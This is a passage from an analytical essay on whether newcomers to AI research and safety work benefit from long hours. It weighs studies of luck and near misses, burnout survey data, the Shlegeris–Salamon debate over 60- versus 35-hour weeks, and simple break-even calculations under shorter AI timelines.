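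Losing the weaker scientists could by itself make the remaining near misses look better, so Wang and colleagues removed winners with few hits and many papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better, and the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved people's work. Traag and colleagues doubt this. They suspect that rejected scientists mostly reapply when their research has gone well, while funded ones reapply either way, and that removing some winners doesn't fully correct for the difference. In their own data, the near misses' advantage was inconsistent across six funders, and a reviewer thought that just one of them was responsible for it.

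None of these studies is about jobs at AI labs, but a first job at a lab brings mentors, computing power and a well-known name on a CV, and these could set off the same process. Someone who got in partly by luck could then build a record that looks like the result of hard work.

One finding about luck also favours working hard early. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) recounts a 2016 study of about 2,900 physics careers by Sinatra and colleagues. They reproduced the pattern of successes by multiplying luck, drawn afresh for each paper, by a factor that stays the same throughout a person's career. A physicist's biggest hit could come at any time. If it is equally likely to be any of 40 papers, the chance that it is among the first four is 10%. If the physicist instead writes eight papers in that early period, and 44 in all, the chance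 of the biggest hit coming early rises to 18%, assuming the extra papers are as good as the others. The constant factor need not be inborn talent, and the model doesn't show whether long hours can raise it.

### Winners who recommend working less

Critics of long hours also cite success stories, which deserve the same suspicion. The mathematician June Huh, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, does about three hours of focused work a day, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Dropped Out to Become a Poet* (2022). Quanta does not profile mathematicians who worked three hours a day and achieved little, so Huh's success doesn't show how well such a schedule usually works.

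Huh's early career also fits poorly with the argument for short days. The short days he described were from his time as a professor at Princeton. While finishing his doctorate, he led what he called an "almost monastic" life, cutting off almost everything else, living on frozen pizza for months at a time and speaking to hardly anyone except his adviser, once a week. Luck also played a large part in his success. In his sixth year as an undergraduate he happened to take a class with Heisuke Hironaka, a Fields medallist, who became his mentor. About a dozen American doctoral programmes considered his application, and all but one rejected him. What he had learned of Hironaka's unusual subject then let him solve a 40-year-old problem as a beginning graduate student.

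The Nobel Prize's *How hard do you need to work?* (2019) collects laureates' advice to young scientists. They recommend sleep, time with family and interests outside the laboratory, and one heading is "Don't work too hard". Paul Nurse warns that people who overwork keep going in the same direction. Elizabeth Blackburn thinks losing sleep is fine for short periods. Yet the article opens by noting that every laureate worked hard, and that Françoise Barré-Sinoussi spent the morning of her wedding in the lab. The laureates may have learned from experience that they overdid it, or they may find it easier to recommend balance after winning the prize. Readers can't tell from the laureates' hard work or advice how much to work without comparing them with scientists who didn't win, many of whom presumably worked hard too.

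## Burnout and the dispute over pace in AI safety

Even if long hours help a newcomer get hired, the newcomer may not be able to keep them up. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment from work and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic job stress. Someone who is worn out after a hard month and recovers over a holiday does not have it. People often use the word more loosely, which makes figures on burnout hard to compare.

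### Hours and health

The long weeks can continue after someone gets the job. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the BBC that big pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026). That is about 13 hours a day, seven days a week. One former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and described going in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". Catching up and fixing things teach a newcomer much less than running new experiments. These are a few people's recollections, and people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate them.

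The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than those who work 35 to 40, and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease. They attributed about 745,000 deaths in 2016 to these hours. But most of those who died were aged 60 to 79 and had worked long hours between the ages of 45 and 74. Strokes are rare among people in their twenties, so a 35% increase adds very little to their risk. For someone planning a year or two of long weeks, burnout is probably the more pressing danger.

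Government researchers are under strain too. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that several staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangers, had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each model's release and to how fast AI was improving and spreading. Hiring more testers would help with the workload, but changing working hours would not slow AI down.

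### The survey of people in high-stakes work

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg and his organisation, Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on AI safety, animal welfare and other high-stakes causes. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, said about 80 people responded. Greenberg said the number varied from about 60 to 110, depending on the question.

Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had experienced some burnout and 56% felt guilt. About half (52%) said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder. Greenberg counted anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function as burnout, so the 59% figure is based on a much broader definition than the one above.

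The 59% figure is also not the rate of burnout in AI safety. Clearer Thinking appears to have recruited through an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. The call also invited people working on climate change and global health. It described the survey as being about psychological challenges, so people who had them had more reason to take part. However, the survey may also have missed people who burned out and left such work, because although the call invited people who had left, they may no longer read the forum. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

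Long hours are only one possible cause of the reported burnout. Hopelessness about AI is another, but only 29% of people reported hopelessness or depression. Even if all of them also reported burnout, they would make up only about half of the people who did.

Guilt was nearly as common as burnout, which fits the idea that the moral stakes wear people down. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", since there is always more to put right in the world. Therapists told Rodriguez that clients working on these problems can enter a constant low-level state of emergency, checking the news repeatedly and feeling unable to slow down. Shorter hours may not help them much if they spend the extra free time reading about the latest model.

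Some members of the community suspect a more ordinary cause, insecure work. Many people in AI safety move between short fellowships and temporary grants, and have to keep applying for the next one. In *Nature*'s international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, who also tend to have temporary contracts, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Most of them were presumably not working to prevent human extinction, so those stakes are unlikely to explain their distress. Others reply that AI safety has more money than academia, so its similar level of distress must come partly from something else. But a well-funded field can still offer mostly temporary jobs. The causes also reinforce one another, since people who need to win another place in three months have a strong reason to work at night.

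### What tired researchers miss

Nathan Lambert, who helps train the open language models Olmo, argues for rest by comparing AI research with rowing. In *Burning out*, published in Interconnects, he recalls joining Cornell University's lightweight rowing team as a walk-on and winning three championships in four years. Training language models feels very similar to him, with distant goals, tiny margins and only a few chances a year to see how the competition is doing. Athletes learn the value of rest, and he thinks that without it, mental sharpness can drop off faster than physical performance. As he gets more burnt out, his writing gets worse and he becomes less able to spot technical dead ends.

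Working longer hours could slow research down if tiredness makes dead ends harder to recognise, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of all ideas are dead ends and that following any idea to the end takes 160 hours. A rested researcher working 40 hours a week recognises a dead end after 40 hours, so each success takes 200 hours on average, or five weeks. A tired researcher working 60 hours a week follows every dead end for the full 160 hours, so each success takes 320 hours on average, or about 5.3 weeks, which is slightly longer despite the extra hours worked each week.

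Lambert thinks the chance to join the leading teams is closing, and that training general models has become a job to do with full commitment or not at all, so he doesn't conclude that people can take it easy and keep up. He often counts himself among the field's work addicts. His comparison with his training as a rower is less demanding than it sounds, because he trained for 20 hours a week. The "996" schedule that some AI companies have adopted, from 9am to 9pm six days a week, comes to 72 hours.

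Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told staff that the company has no overtime or performance targets. "If you push too hard, you can't do research," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek's founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* (2026). DeepSeek assigns tasks for only half the working day, lets researchers choose how to spend the rest, and takes on very few things at once.

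Investors valued DeepSeek at about $60 billion in June 2026, so if Liang's account is accurate, an AI company can do very well without compulsory overtime. But Liang is the company's founder, and DeepSeek is another success story. He also said that no one manages his researchers, so it is unclear how many of them choose to work in the evening. Applicants would also have to meet DeepSeek's hiring bar to work those hours.

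### Shlegeris and Salamon

In 2022 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, wrote that she saw more burnout than she thought was best for reducing the risk from AI. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked her how much burnout would be best and suggested, without much confidence, that the answer might be a lot.

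Shlegeris thought a reasonable number of people would meet the hiring bar if they could work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. Such a person might do the most good on average by trying the 60-hour week, even at the risk of burning out and leaving AI safety work permanently. The case is stronger if work done now is worth much more than work done later, for example because many more people will soon join the field.

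Salamon agreed that this would be right in some circumstances, but she didn't believe she lived in such a world. A single engineering project would have to be the only thing that could affect the outcome, and each person's work would have to matter for only a year or two, because either AI or many new people would have arrived by then. Under those conditions, she thought obsessive work would even feel saner than stopping at 35 hours.

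She expected most newcomers to be more productive after two years than when they started, which would roughly make up for the growing number of people in the field. Teams would also want veterans who knew how they worked. Salamon had made this mistake herself. In 2009 she decided she could cut corners because she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, after which she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later she still thought her contribution mattered.

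She also did not think that most of the outcome depended on any single project. Someone just above a team's hiring bar adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, and takes up the time of managers who have little to spare. The same person could do useful work elsewhere.

Finally, Salamon thought the field was still confused about what would help. It needed people who notice when a project has stopped making sense and who will backtrack even if they lose face. She usually expected more of this from people who average 35 hours a week than from those who average 60. Working 60 hours a week for a long time often means giving up important personal goals, and she thought people who give up such goals find it hard to care sincerely about things. She did not object to short sprints, or to trying a 60-hour week if the idea appeals.

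Salamon was also uneasy about the whole way of reasoning. She thought that when nobody knows which plans will work, talking about people as labour, and about how much more some are worth than others, makes them afraid to share what they really think. She was still glad that Shlegeris had given his honest view, and he replied that he agreed with much of hers. Another participant suggested trying several teams to find a job in which 60 hours is bearable, rather than taking a 60-hour job to see whether it leads to burnout.

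Neither Shlegeris nor Salamon had data on how people at 35 and 60 hours a week compare.

### How long a sprint has to last

Suppose that one person works 60 hours a week, burns out after t years and never returns, while another works 35 hours a week for all of the H years that matter. If every hour produces the same amount, their total output is equal when

60·t = 35·H, or t = 0.58·H.

If five years matter, the first person has to last 2.9 years to match the second. The table shows how other assumptions change this.

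| Assumption | Time needed at 60 hours a week |
|---|---|
| Five years matter, all hours equal | 2.9 years |
| Two years matter | 1.2 years |
| One year matters | 7 months |
| Five years matter, hours above 40 count half | 3.5 years |
| Five years matter, hours above 40 add nothing | 4.4 years |
| Five years matter, an hour's value falls 30% a year | 1.9 years |
| Five years matter, skill grows 20% a year at any hours | 3.4 years |

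The 30% fall represents Shlegeris's idea that work is worth more now than later, and the 20% growth represents Salamon's idea that people become more valuable over time. Her point changes the break-even only if some skills take calendar time to develop, as judgement may if it comes from seeing how projects turn out. If skill depends only on total hours worked, the break-even stays at 2.9 years, because the person working 60 hours also learns faster.

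A hiring bar can make a much larger difference. If someone working 35 hours gets no job and does nothing useful instead, a few productive weeks at 60 hours are enough to come out ahead. If they could do other work worth half as much per hour, the break-even over five years is 1.5 years. But suppose the next candidate would have done the job 90% as well. The new hire then adds the equivalent of only 6 hours a week to the team, while the other work would have been worth 17.5, so even five years without burning out would not be enough. (This is too harsh if the displaced candidate also finds something useful to do.)

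Shlegeris described a gamble, since some people who try working 60 hours a week do not burn out. If those who burn out last one year and the rest last all five, trying 60 hours produces more on average than a steady 35 as long as the chance of burning out is below about 52%. That is a high tolerance for risk, but it assumes that every hour is equally productive and that there is no hiring bar. If hours above 40 are half as productive, the limit falls to 37%.

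These calculations include only output and leave out any further loss to a person who burns out and leaves. One person who had left a job working with children for a career in effective altruism described being unproductive and unhappy for years. When they tried to return to their old job, they found they could no longer do it as well, and their confidence and finances suffered.

### What shorter timelines change

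When Salamon replied to Shlegeris in 2022, she thought AI that would transform the world was probably more than two years away, and probably more than five. Anyone who planned for two years and burned out in 2024 gave up too early. Forecast timelines have since become much shorter.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly again. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

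If they are right, the time limit in Salamon's concession roughly applies. Someone who can last two years at 60 hours a week produces more than a colleague at 35 over any period shorter than 3.4 years. But the forecast is uncertain, and a sprint does badly if the work matters for longer than expected. Suppose there is an even chance that only one more year of work matters and an even chance that five do. Someone who works 60 hours a week and burns out after a year produces 60 units of work, while someone who works 35 hours a week for as long as it matters produces 105 on average. The first person would have to last 2.5 years to match that.

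The right pace also depends on what human researchers will do once AI can replace them. If their work becomes nearly worthless, they should do as much as possible before then. If people still have to check the research AI produces and decide whether to trust it, the most important period may come afterwards, and that would be a bad time for experienced researchers to be exhausted.

Short timelines don't satisfy the other half of Salamon's condition, which is that everything depends on a single project. Several companies are building advanced AI, and safety work includes policy and outside testing as well as engineering. Confusing problems still need people who can change their minds, perhaps more so when there is little time to correct a mistake. Her argument that people become more valuable over time is weaker if they have only a year. If Perez is right that beginners take 6 to 18 months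 to become good at research, a one-year sprint may be mostly training for them.

### Praise for overwork

Greenberg told Rodriguez that people can feel they earn social credit by being the hardest worker, and then compete over "who can grind themselves the hardest". He thought this could go past the point where anyone admires it. Rodriguez said she had told herself she wanted to work harder purely for the good it would do, but on reflection she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her.

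People in the wider AI industry praise overwork more openly. ChinaTechNews quotes the investor Harry Stebbings calling a seven-day week "the required velocity to win right now". China's highest court, however, declared the 996 schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) illegal in 2021. Lambert thinks that much of the talk about such schedules is showing off on social media, but that enough of it is real to affect him and his friends.

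The AI safety community also often advises people to rest. Some members run free peer-support groups, and others have asked people to stop treating extreme dedication as a virtue. Greenberg thinks alternating between frantic work and collapse is a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results. A newcomer may hear advice to rest from people who also admire colleagues for not resting.

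In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied gives a reason to slow down that does not depend on burnout. He argues that people are very unsure whether their work does good or harm, so they should reason about it very carefully. Trying very hard makes them more likely to believe whatever justifies what they are already doing and leaves them less room to reflect, so other things being equal, they should try less hard. AI safety researchers face this uncertainty because a technique for making models behave well can also make them more useful, which speeds up the race to build them.

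How much this matters depends on how sure a person can be of doing good. Suppose the work helps with probability p and otherwise does equal harm, so an hour is worth 2p − 1 on average. If p is 70% at 35 hours a week and falls to 60% at 60 hours, the shorter week is worth 14 units and the longer one 12. If p instead falls from 90% to 80%, the shorter week is worth 28 and the longer one 36. Schmied's argument is therefore strongest for people whose work could easily backfire, and weaker for a beginner practising a skill. Some people could also protect their judgement without working much less by setting aside regular time to think about direction, as Hamming did on Friday afternoons.
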